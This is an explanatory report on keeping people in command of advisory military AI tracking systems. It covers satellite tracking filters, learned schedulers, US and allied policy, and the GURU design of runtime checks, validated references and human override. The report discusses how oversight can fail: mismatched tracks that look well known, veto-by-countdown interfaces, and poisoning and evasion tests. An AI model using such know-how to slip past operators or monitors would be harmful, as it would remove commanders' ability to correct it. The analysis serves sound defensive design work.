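# Keeping Humans in Command of Military AI: Advisory Tracking Systems, Validated Reference Models and Their Testing

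## What a learned tracking system does and where people decide

Armed forces keep running estimates, called tracks, of where satellites, aircraft and missiles are and where each is heading. Software builds each object's track from successive measurements by radars, telescopes and other sensors. In newer systems, learned models do part of this work. A learned model is trained on data, while older software follows written rules or physical equations. The model can also suggest where a sensor should look next. The system is advisory as long as that suggestion has no effect until a person adopts it. Since June 2026, United States policy has required national-security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Testing for any of these properties starts with knowing which part of tracking the model does and which choices are left to people.

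Space surveillance is a well-documented case. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) reported that surveillance networks were regularly tracking about 47,360 objects in Earth orbit in early November 2026, and that about 15,800 satellites were still working. Its statistical model estimates about 68,450 objects larger than ten centimetres, so the catalogue is incomplete. In the United States, the 18th Space Defense Squadron is responsible for maintaining custody of everything in orbit, which means tracking each object well enough to find it again and know it is the same one. The squadron had roughly 115 permanent staff in April 2024, according to US Space Force's *18th Space Defense Squadron*. The ATLAS system has been one of its primary tools since late September 2025. Ayre, in *ATLAS*, lists catalogue upkeep, matching of observations to objects, manoeuvre detection and sensor planning among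 the system's functions, but does not say which, if any, use learned models.

As a simpler example, a much smaller tracking centre has one telescope and one free slot in tonight's observing schedule, but its staff want to observe three satellites, A, B and C.

### From a measurement to a prediction

Suppose the telescope records a faint point of light near where satellite A should be. Software must first decide whether the image contains an object. The classical method is a threshold that an engineer sets by hand. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) used this method to search weather radar data for falling rocket debris, as they report in *GURU*, a paper on an automation system from their own company, MSBAI. They kept echoes that were above a set strength and had risen by at least 6 decibels since the previous scan, and grouped neighbouring cells into clusters of three or more. A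 learned detector replaces those hand-set numbers with a trained classifier. It may detect fainter objects, but an engineer can no longer trace a missed detection to one setting.

The system then matches the detection to a track, a step called association. Distance in kilometres is a poor guide, because some tracks are much more uncertain than others. Each track therefore has a covariance, a matrix describing how uncertain the track is in each direction and how those uncertainties depend on one another. A gap of ten kilometres is unremarkable if the expected error is also ten kilometres, but suggests a wrong match if the expected error is a hundred metres. The Mahalanobis distance measures the gap in units of that expected error. Hiles, Matoušek and colleagues (2025), in *Stone Soup*, used it in an aircraft tracker: the software computes the distance between every prediction and every detection,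 picks the best overall set of pairs, and counts a track as unobserved if its nearest detection is more than 5 units away. Other classical methods keep several possible pairings until later measurements show which is right. A learned model can replace the distance score with one that also uses brightness or past behaviour.

Association is hard in practice, even when nobody is trying to deceive. *The First Orbital Flight of the ELROI Optical Satellite License Plate* (2019) reports that a launch on 3 December 2018 put 65 objects into orbit, and that 19 of them were still unnamed in the public catalogue more than four months later. The catalogue had tracks for these 19 objects but did not identify which satellite each track belonged to.

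Once the software has credited the point of light to A, it updates A's track. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet*, set out in roughly this form:

S = H P Hᵀ + R

W = P Hᵀ S⁻¹

x_new = x + W (z − H x)

P_new = P − W S Wᵀ

Here x is the predicted state of the object (its position and velocity), P is the covariance of that prediction, z is the measurement and R is the covariance of the measurement's error. H converts a state into the measurement expected from it, so z − H x is the difference between the actual and expected measurements, and S is the covariance of that difference. The gain W sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. For a single coordinate with a predicted error of 3 kilometres and a sensor error of 1 kilometre, P is 9, R is 1, S is 10 and W is 0.9.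 If the sensor measures the object 2 kilometres ahead of its predicted position, the estimate moves 1.8 kilometres forward, and the remaining variance is 0.9, an error of about 0.95 kilometres.

The gain, W, is the part that researchers have most often had a learned model compute. *KalmanNet* (Revach and colleagues, 2021) uses a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory, to output W directly from the differences between successive measurements, between successive estimates, and between predictions and what followed. Engineers therefore don't have to specify the noise in the sensor or in the object's motion, which they often have to guess. In simulations where the filter's motion model did not quite fit the true motion, the network clearly outperformed the classical filters, while a network with no physical model failed to converge. *IMMNet* (2026) applies the same idea to manoeuvring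 targets.

A drawback of the original KalmanNet is that it does not carry the covariance, P, forward; it is trained only to keep the error in the state small. Both the distance score in association and the choice of the next observation need P, so a designer who swaps in the network must get it elsewhere. The early results also did not carry over well to real sensors. Mehrfard and colleagues, most of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, report that on automotive radar data the base version was less accurate than rule-based filters and tracked unstably. Their extension, which does estimate a covariance, narrows the gap. A French analysis of another extension, *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025), found that it was accurate under unfamiliar measurement noise but that its learned covariances did not always match the actual errors.

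Classical filters have this fault too. Hiles and colleagues point out that the extended Kalman filter, the usual version for curved motion and awkward sensor geometry, tends to understate its covariance when the problem is strongly nonlinear or the uncertainty is large. Engineers know from the mathematics when to expect this, whereas with a learned covariance they have to find out by testing.

Between observations, a propagator extends the track by computing an object's future path from its present state and the forces on it. Anyone can do this with public orbit data and a standard propagator called SGP4, although Grosvenor and colleagues put the error in those data at around a kilometre. A propagator also cannot predict a thruster firing, which is the weakness their learned forecaster is meant to address. The forecaster takes up to 28 days of an object's history and forecasts up to 72 hours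 ahead in routine use. Its output is an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the expected behaviour, rather than a position. The developers report that in a two-dimensional plot of these embeddings, across 14,710 objects, a straight line separated periods with a manoeuvre from periods without one almost perfectly, with a score of about 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, they use the forecaster only to flag and rank. They use physics-based propagation to calculate the time of closest approach between two objects, the distance at which they pass and the probability of a collision.

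### Choosing the next observation

The centre now has an updated track for A and one free slot. Sensor tasking is the choice of which sensor observes which object, and when. Leiva-Vélez, Quiros and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, state the problem formally. The catalogue holds an estimate and a covariance for every object, along with attributes such as priority and brightness. At each step every sensor takes one object or none, subject to what it can physically see. The aim is to keep the total of the following as low as possible over the planning period, where J measures the uncertainty left in the catalogue, U is the cost of using and turning the sensors, and λ sets the weight between them:

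J(catalogue after the step) + λ U(assignments)

One telescope can be assigned to satellite A, B or C, or to none, which gives four options. With M sensors and N objects there are (N + 1)ᴹ joint assignments, so 24 sensors and 20,000 objects allow about 10¹⁰³ combinations, including impossible ones.

While the telescope observes A, the tracks of B and C are predicted forward without new measurements, so their covariances grow. If a satellite goes unobserved for long enough, the region where it might be becomes larger than the telescope's field of view. The centre then has to search for it and may no longer be able to prove which satellite it has found. Objects near the Earth can also be in view for only a few minutes during a single pass over a ground sensor, compared with 10 to 20 hours for objects out towards the Moon, according to *Probabilistic Methods for Initial Orbit Determination and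 Orbit Determination in Cislunar Space* (2026).

Adding sensors eases the shortage but does not end it. Major General Gregory Gagnon, then the Space Force's head of intelligence, said in May 2024 that the service was watching about 1,000 priority objects out of 9,500 satellites, using 600 telescopes, radars and other sensors around the world. Breaking Defense (2024), which reported his remarks, also says that warnings of satellite manoeuvres had risen from six or seven a month in the service's early days to about 11,000 a month, or about 15 an hour. Any of these can prompt a request for another look. Draft doctrine in US Space Force's *Space Doctrine Publication 3-100, Space Domain Awareness* (2023) warns that anomalous indications can needlessly use up sensors, planners and operators. The Space Force's own deep-space telescopes, called GEODSS, are at only three sites, though US Space Force's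 *The Mighty Watchful Eye* describes an upgrade that doubles their search speed.

Classical schedulers score each possible look by how much it would shrink the covariance or how much information it would add, then search for a good combination. They are not obsolete, and Leiva-Vélez and colleagues cite one that handles about 20,000 objects with 24 sensors. But a scheduler that takes only the most valuable look of the moment can neglect objects that are hard to see or whose tracks are degrading fast. VISTA replaces the search with a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward in a simulator). In the paper's large simulated scenario, it left 97.5 per cent less uncertainty after five hours than the best classical method it was compared with.

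That figure comes from a simplified simulation. The satellites follow idealised orbits and never manoeuvre, and the simulator leaves out detection, association and orbit determination. The scheduler also receives each object's simulated path rather than an estimate that could be wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a learned policy can allocate observations well when the tracks are right, but it is not evidence of how the policy performs when they are wrong.

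### Three decisions that look like one

A screen at the tracking centre might show satellite A, a warning that it will pass close to a friendly satellite, and a recommended response. This situation involves three separate decisions. A person or software has judged that A's track is right, and a person or software has chosen what the telescope observes next. Someone must still decide whether to move the friendly satellite, warn its operator or do nothing.

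Tracking an object, choosing where to observe and deciding what to do about the object call for different evidence. Later measurements can show whether a track was right. It is harder to judge a choice of where to point the telescope, because nobody sees what it would have found elsewhere. What to do about the object depends on things no track contains, such as how much fuel the friendly satellite can spare, what A's owner intends and what risk the commander will accept.

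People are also involved to different degrees. Software makes most associations, because there are far too many for anyone to review. Gagnon described the manoeuvre alerts as the work of trained personnel in the United States and 11 other countries, so people help judge what is true, at least when something unusual has happened. He said that a commander, informed by intelligence officers, decides whether to move a satellite. Grosvenor and colleagues also leave that decision to a person. Their console calculates possible avoidance manoeuvres, and an operator has to approve one before anything goes to the satellite.

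Approval at that last point gives less protection than it seems to. If the point of light came from B, which was crossing the same patch of sky, the update moves A's estimate towards B. It also shrinks A's covariance by exactly as much as a correct measurement would have, because the measured value z does not appear in the formula for P_new. A now appears well known, so a scheduler that ranks satellites by uncertainty puts it near the bottom of the list and gives C the observation that could have exposed the mistake. When the telescope does return to A, the real satellite may lie so far outside the shrunken covariance that the association step rejects it and the system loses custody.

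Meanwhile the centre computes how closely A will pass the friendly satellite, starting from the wrong position and with too small a margin of error. The arithmetic is correct, so the operator who reviews it finds nothing wrong. The commander may then use fuel to avoid a close approach that would never have happened, or leave the satellite where it is when a close approach is coming.

Military decision support outside the space domain follows the same pattern. The best-known American system is Maven Smart System, which let 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examine two further uses. One is resupplying artillery units with ammunition, where planners forecast demand, collect stock reports that are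 reputedly incomplete and inaccurate, write an order and plan the deliveries. The other is the air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process that matches targets with weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers. They expect software to cut the cycle's scheduling step from between 12 and 18 hours to a few hours, though neither system exists yet and they leave the choice of weapons to experienced planners. They also describe how a factual error can lead to an attack. A target moves to the no-strike list, but a planner works from an old copy of the spreadsheet and aircraft attack it. For both uses, they find that the main obstacle is getting access to data, not writing software. A scheduling program may find two suitable aircraft and two free pilots, but if only the squadron knows whether those pilots are currently qualified on the missile, somebody still has to phone the squadron to check.

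## Establish what the rules require

A team building the tracking centre's software for the US military has to work from several documents, some more binding than others. A presidential memorandum binds every national-security agency but sets no pass marks. A Pentagon directive has detailed rules about human judgement, but they cover weapons and may not apply to a telescope. A Pentagon test manual gives the most specific guidance on evidence, but it excludes reinforcement learning, the technique used to train the scheduler VISTA.

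### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) is an order to cabinet secretaries and agency heads, including the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense). It binds the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that develops or uses national security systems. It affects companies through their contracts. It creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so compliance depends largely on the executive branch policing itself.

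The four properties appear in a paragraph headed Assurance, under which agencies "shall assure" that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable by design. The paragraph has no exception for unarmed or advisory systems, so it covers the tracking centre's software, which only makes recommendations. It also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification, but for confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. Only reliability is on both lists. A programme could meet the testing requirement by testing for reliability and security, and still have no evidence that anyone can steer or control the system.

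The memorandum assigned the test methods to the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence. They had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standardised methods to two White House officials for review. The methods are to be published only "where appropriate", so some may stay classified. A joint strategy for AI risk management and baseline security had the same deadline. A programme that cannot obtain these documents has to write its own criteria and defend them.

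Agencies must also make sure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" could grammatically qualify all of those acts or only modification. On either reading, the tracking centre's supplier cannot install a new ranking model without the government's knowledge and approval. It also cannot include a licence check that shuts the software down when a payment is late. The centre still needs a way to stop the model, but the government must hold that control. If the model runs only on the supplier's servers, the supplier can always switch it off, so the simplest remedy is for the centre to hold its own copy.

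The memorandum's Accountability paragraph forbids agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. It also holds commanders and agency heads responsible for meeting privacy and civil liberties obligations. Nothing in the memorandum requires a person to approve a recommendation before it takes effect. If the centre wants its staff to adopt or reject every telescope assignment, the programme has to write that into its own requirements.

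### What changed, and compared with what

The terms on vendors followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred its model from use in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded to use the model for all lawful purposes and designated the company a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agency heads can grant temporary exceptions.

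Nguyen and Horowitz, both fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, assess the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum establishes government control of deployed systems but doesn't settle whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what those systems may lawfully do. He wants Congress to put the main provisions into law. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official responsible for policy on emerging capabilities, finds more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the memorandum's language suggests. He doubts whether this White House will carry out the parts on accountability.

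EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, judges NSPM-11 more harshly in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25, whose accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum risk-management practices. EPIC points out, fairly, that the text of the new memorandum has no equivalent. However, the memorandum also orders a new governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, along with a classified annex, and those could restore some of the safeguards.

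By contrast, Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), written for the Arms Control Association, treats the memorandum as a turn towards caution, citing its testing duty, its ban on unlawful surveillance and its protection against contractors with their own agendas. Klare and EPIC disagree largely because they use different baselines. Klare compares NSPM-11 with the Trump administration's own 2025 policy, which set out to dismantle regulatory barriers, while EPIC compares it with the framework it replaced. Programme managers now have a firmer duty to test than in 2025, but fewer written instructions on managing the risks than under Biden.

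### When the weapons directive applies

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the department first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The directive applies to every part of the department. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

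The directive does not fix how much judgement is appropriate, and it does not require a person to approve every shot. The department can approve weapons that select and engage targets on their own, but most of these need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need that senior review. Both kinds need realistic testing against an adversary who adapts, and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The interface must show which actions fall to the operator and which to the system, report the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* adds a statutory duty to give notice of waivers.

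The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems. A telescope is unarmed, and software that ranks satellites A, B and C for observation applies no force, so on a plain reading the directive does not cover the tracking centre.

The centre's software could become part of a weapon system without being changed. This could happen if the centre started sending A's track to a unit that jams satellites, and the unit used the ranking to choose which satellite to jam. The directive covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, which would include jamming. Its glossary also classes weapon systems that use autonomy to track, identify or prioritise targets as semi-autonomous, provided that an operator still selects the target. The software's developers should put its intended use in writing and get a legal review before anyone connects the tracks to a weapon.

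*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the software kill chain, the linked steps from finding a target to attacking it, should count as a weapon system in its own right. That definition would bring more advisory trackers under the directive. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the present definitions.

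NSPM-11 ordered a revised directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and annual reviews after that. No revision appears to be public as of early December 2026, although the department could have issued one without publishing it. Until a new text is available, the 2023 version is the one to work from. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the department would limit the harm if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

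Congress may define the standard itself. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would keep the phrase about human judgement and say what it requires, including:

- supervision by human operators, with the means to intervene or terminate
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
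- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

A committee draft binds nobody, but a programme can treat this list as an early indication of what a tester may have to show.

Military doctrine has been moving in a different direction. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers an unpublished April 2026 revision of the manual on choosing targets, which Bloomberg reviewed. The revision describes possible future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, whereas today people initiate the actions. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The revision's description does not authorise any particular system, but developers should not assume that advisory software will stay advisory.

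For AI outside weapons, the closest equivalent to the human-judgement rule is the department's five ethical principles from 2020, which the directive reproduces. AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care and remain answerable for the AI they use. "Governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for putting responsible AI into practice. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of them for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, stressed that it is a memo and "not a department instruction". KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports the results of her office's survey of officials on ten projects. Four said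 that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, but the answers suggest that a principle has little effect until someone makes it a project requirement.

### What operational testers have to cover

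Operational testing examines whether a system works for its real users in realistic conditions. DoD Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets the procedures for AI. It binds the department's components, including programme managers and test agencies. It defines an AI-enabled system to include any software that uses AI, even in part, so it covers advisory systems as well as weapons. The manual affects suppliers through their contracts, which testers help to shape so that testers can obtain the training data, models and training methods.

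The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, issued the manual, which took effect on 9 December 2024. A programme should confirm that the manual is still current before relying on it, because NSPM-11 directed agencies to update all relevant guidance and review it every year. Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the Director's office by two-thirds. The Senate committee's draft would give the same office the job of making sure that the systems it covers work against adaptive adversaries.

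The manual's limited scope is a more immediate difficulty. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI", which the department intends to add once test procedures mature. At the tracking centre, the manual would cover a filter like KalmanNet, which is trained on simulated paths whose true positions are known, but not a scheduler like VISTA, which learns by trial and reward to choose what to observe next. The centre could buy both in one package. NSPM-11's assurance duty covers both, which is a good reason to apply the manual's methods to the whole package.

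The most concrete rules concern data. Developers use a training set to build the model and a validation set to tune it. They share a third set with the testers, so that both sides measure the finished model in the same way. The testers also need an independent set that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the other three. It must represent real operations, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and include conditions absent from training. For the centre, that could mean recorded nights on which satellite B crosses A's patch of sky. If the supplier had already tuned the software on those nights, a good score would show only that it could repeat a known answer.

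The manual requires tests of the model inside the complete system but makes tests of the model by itself optional. This suits the tracking problem because, in the mix-up between A and B, the filter and the close-approach calculation could each pass a component test, and only a test of the whole chain would reveal the wrong association.

The complete system includes the people who use it, so testers must assess how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it performs outside its expected range. They must also assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. A test in which the operator only confirms correct recommendations would provide no evidence of either ability.

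The manual also requires survivability tests to include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from, and evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs to fool it. After fielding, test organisations have to support monitoring, timely detection of changes in the incoming data, and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The manual does not set a minimum accuracy for any of this, so the programme has to set those numbers in its own requirements.

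### Britain and NATO

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 (2024), a Joint Service Publication on dependable AI, covers AI across defence, so it would apply to a British tracking centre whether or not the centre was part of a weapon. Part 1 is a directive that defence staff must follow. It makes designated senior officers responsible for ensuring that AI in their part of the department meets the policy. Britain's five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. "Understanding", which requires the people involved with a system to know enough about how it works, has no direct counterpart among the four properties in NSPM-11. Steerability is one of those four properties, but the British list has no separate principle for it.

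NATO's defence ministers agreed six principles in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These are political commitments and do not set out a test procedure. Governability is close to the American principle of the same name. An American programme that hopes to share its tracker with allies would do well to keep evidence of how the system reaches its recommendations, since Britain and NATO both expect such evidence and NSPM-11 does not mention it.

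### Turning the four properties into questions

NSPM-11 defines all four properties. Nguyen calls the standard precise, but a tester would soon find gaps in it.

Reliability is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". The programme has to define both the requirement and the conditions. The centre might specify clear nights, satellites above a certain brightness, and no more than two days since the last observation. Robustness concerns performance across varied circumstances, including those outside the intended conditions, so the boundary between reliability and robustness depends on the specification. A thruster firing by A tests reliability if the specification includes satellites that manoeuvre, and robustness if it doesn't. A supplier could make its software look more reliable by narrowing the conditions, so a tester should read the specification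 before the scores.

The definition of robustness also refers only to maintaining "a level of performance", without specifying the level. A tracker whose error rises from one kilometre to fifty and stays there would still fit that wording. The centre needs a minimum standard, such as a maximum acceptable error, and a rule that the system must warn staff before it loses custody of a satellite.

The White House memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. It does not specify whose objectives, whereas Nguyen's version, "steerable to the commander's intent", does. A tester cannot read objectives from a neural network's internals, but can change an instruction and check whether the output changes as intended. Suppose the commander wants the telescope to turn less often. In a classical scheduler, an engineer raises λ,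 the weight of the penalty on sensor use, and the next plan reflects the change. A learned policy may have been trained with a single fixed value of λ and have no input for a new one. Staff could then change the setting on the screen, but the ranking would stay the same until somebody retrained the model.

Controllability means monitoring a system's operation and outcomes and taking corrective action "as needed", but the definition includes no deadline for that action. An operator who rejects a bad recommendation an hour after the telescope's slot has passed can't recover the observation. Monitoring can fail even earlier. After the mix-up with B, the screen would still show A as well tracked, so the operator would have no reason to overrule the system, despite being able to.

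The questions in the table cover what the definitions leave out. The programme must set the numerical limits before testing starts, so that nobody can choose them to fit the results.

| Property | Definition in NSPM-11, in brief | Question for the tester at the tracking centre |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | On nights within the specified conditions, does the software match points of light to the right satellites often enough, and does A's true position fall inside the reported error region as often as it should? |
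| Robust | Maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended conditions | When B crosses A's patch of sky, A manoeuvres unexpectedly or an adversary supplies false measurements, does the error stay within the agreed limit, or does the system warn staff before it loses A? |
| Steerable | Allows people to shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | When the commander raises C's priority or restricts where the telescope may point, does the next ranking change as intended, without retraining and without unwanted changes elsewhere? |
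| Controllable | Allows people to monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action | Can the officer on duty notice that A's track is wrong, reject the recommendation and switch to the classical scheduler before the telescope's slot begins, without the supplier's help? |

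## Divide authority between the model, the checks and the people

Testers can judge whether the duty officer can overrule the software only if the design states what the software may do without her. NSPM-11 leaves that to the programme, so the tracking centre's designers have to write down, for each decision, what the learned model may do, what can block it and who has the final say.

### From offering options to acting alone

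Designers often start from a scale of automation by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. The scale has ten levels, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it without having to tell anyone. Four points on it matter most for the telescope:

- Offering options: the screen lists satellites A, B and C with their scores, and an officer picks one and enters the command.
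- Acting on approval: the software selects C and prepares the command, but the telescope turns only after an officer approves.
- Acting unless vetoed: the software selects C and displays its choice, and the telescope turns at a set time unless an officer cancels.
- Acting alone: the software selects C and turns the telescope, and an officer may read about it in the log.

A system that offers options or acts only on approval is advisory, because nothing happens until a person adopts its output. A system that acts unless vetoed is not advisory, although its screen can look almost the same. Suppose the console shows "Recommended: observe C" above a 60-second countdown, and the telescope turns to C when the countdown ends. If the officer is on the phone about another satellite, the telescope turns anyway. The log shows a recommendation that nobody opposed, whether she agreed with it, never read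 it or was out of the room. A longer countdown gives her more time to object, but the software can still act without her agreement.

If a recommendation goes unanswered, the telescope should keep following the schedule that the classical scheduler produced and an officer approved at the start of the shift. Cancelling every unanswered recommendation would also keep the system advisory, but it would waste telescope time.

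Letting the software act unless an officer vetoes it can be reasonable for routine observations. The programme should then call the system supervised rather than advisory, and test whether officers can cancel in time. There is also an argument for stopping short of full automation even where the software performs well. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (*Ergonomics*, 1999) reports an experiment on this and describes intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, so that they understand the situation better and have less trouble when they need to step in.

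A single system can operate at several levels at once. The centre's software matches most points of light to tracks without anyone's approval, even if every telescope command needs a signature. When it assigns B's light to A, A's track and the ranking the officer sees both change immediately. The designers therefore need to set a level for each function, including those whose results are never shown as recommendations.

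### How GURU divides authority

Grosvenor and colleagues propose a division of authority for their automation system, GURU. They work for its developer, MSBAI, so they have a commercial interest in persuading buyers that the design is right.

In GURU, learned models propose and rank actions. A rules engine, software with explicit written limits, checks each consequential action before it reaches a tool or a machine. It can block the action, switch to a fallback or refer it to a person. A validated reference, such as a physics solver or a propagator, confirms the result. People set the goals and limits, approve consequential actions and can override the system. Language models translate people's requests into a structured form, help them review evidence and operate engineering software, but they make no consequential decisions.

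The veto is "non-compensatory", meaning a good score on one measure cannot make up for breaking a limit on another. If observing C would push the telescope past its mechanical stop, the command stays blocked however valuable the observation is. The design extends an older one called Simplex, in which a fast but unverified controller runs the machine until it nears the edge of its safe range. A simpler, verified controller then takes over.

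Grosvenor and colleagues summarise the design in five requirements, R1 to R5. The table applies each to the tracking centre and gives the closest provision in NSPM-11.

| Requirement | At the tracking centre | Closest provision in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| R1. A validated reference that decides | A propagator of known accuracy, not the learned forecast, establishes where A will be | None |
| R2. An independent runtime check on every consequential action | Separate software blocks any command that breaks the telescope's limits | None |
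| R3. Explicit handling of unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty | The software warns staff when A behaves unlike anything in the training data | Robustness outside intended conditions, with no duty to detect those conditions |
| R4. A human who retains override authority | The duty officer can reject the ranking and switch to the classical scheduler | Controllability, which includes corrective action but does not specify who takes it |
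| R5. A documented lifecycle | The centre keeps a record of every model version, its training data and its tests | Testing, evaluation, validation and verification, with no required record for each version |

Suppose the centre lets the learned matcher check its own work by accepting any match with confidence above 90 per cent, and the matcher reports 95 per cent confidence that a point of light is A. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that such a score cannot satisfy R1 or R2. A model can report high confidence in a wrong answer in conditions missing from its training data, which are the conditions where a check matters most. The score also comes from the model it is supposed to judge. If the training data included no crossing satellites, that gap affects the score as well as the match. A second model trained on the same nights may repeat the mistake. Grosvenor and colleagues do accept confidence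 as useful evidence under R3, where it can flag doubtful cases.

In their work on simulating airflow around aircraft, a learned model chose the settings for a simulation and reported 0.90 confidence in them. The physics solver then showed that the simulation diverged, meaning that it never settled on a solution. The same work shows that a model can be useful without final authority. Letting a learned model choose the settings raised the share of simulations that converged from 39 to 74 per cent on aircraft shapes new to the system, and the solver judged convergence throughout.

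The argument about confidence is sound, but it also weakens some of GURU's own evidence. For satellites, the paper's evidence for R2 includes rerunning each alert about 30 times with small changes to the input to see whether the result holds. These reruns belong under R3 because they measure how stable the detector is, and a detector with a systematic fault could give the same wrong answer every time.

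Some components also still lack the gate that should catch unfamiliar inputs, and MSBAI has not yet mapped an assurance case (the written argument linking test evidence to claims about the system) to the relevant standards. A buyer should ask which of the five requirements the version on offer meets.

### Whether official guidance requires this division

Grosvenor and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern". They are more careful in the introduction, where they acknowledge that their sources differ in status and do not form one certification regime, but maintain that the sources have converged on the five requirements.

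NSPM-11, the White House memorandum used as the national-security source, does not support R1 or R2. It never mentions a validated reference or a runtime check. It does require validation, but a tester could meet that requirement by comparing the model with a trusted propagator before fielding. R1 also requires the propagator to keep confirming results during operation. A tracker consisting of a single neural network could satisfy the memorandum's wording if it passed its tests and staff could correct it. The test methods due under the memorandum might be stricter. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicts in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the memorandum's four pillars, including assurance, will reach suppliers as contract requirements.

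The nuclear evidence comes mainly from a 2024 "gap assessment" for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil reactors in the United States. Grosvenor and colleagues write that, under this assessment, physics-based models are expected in safety-significant roles. The assessment is not a rule. The NRC describes the project as an assessment of whether its existing regulations and guidance are adequate for AI, and Nuclear Engineering International attributes the report to a contractor, the Southwest Research Institute. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists finding gaps that could require new or updated rules as one of the project's aims. Dennis, a senior data scientist at the commission, said earlier that year that the current regulations were fairly flexible, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements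 for AI* (2025). The other nuclear source, a rule on very small reactors, is still a proposal.

Grosvenor and colleagues cite concept papers from the European aviation regulator, a roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and a process standard still in development. They say these documents place learned components behind independent monitors, which is close to R2. They also cite an airspace management system that the FAA fielded in September 2026, under which air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. This supports R4, but it does not show whether a validated reference confirms the software's output.

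Engineers in several safety-critical fields seem to favour independent monitors and human override. That is a good reason to copy the design, but it doesn't create a legal duty, so if the tracking centre wants R1 and R2, it has to put them in the contract.

### What physics can settle

GURU's developers repeatedly write that validated physics "confirms and decides", but these are different jobs. Physics can determine whether C will be above the horizon tonight and whether the telescope can turn to it in time. It can also give the distance at which A will pass the friendly satellite, if A's track is right.

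Whether C deserves the slot more than A depends on how much the commander values each satellite, so physics cannot settle it. Physics also cannot settle whether avoiding a collision is worth the fuel, because a commander might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision for one satellite and not for another. Even when software applies a fixed limit automatically, a person chose that limit.

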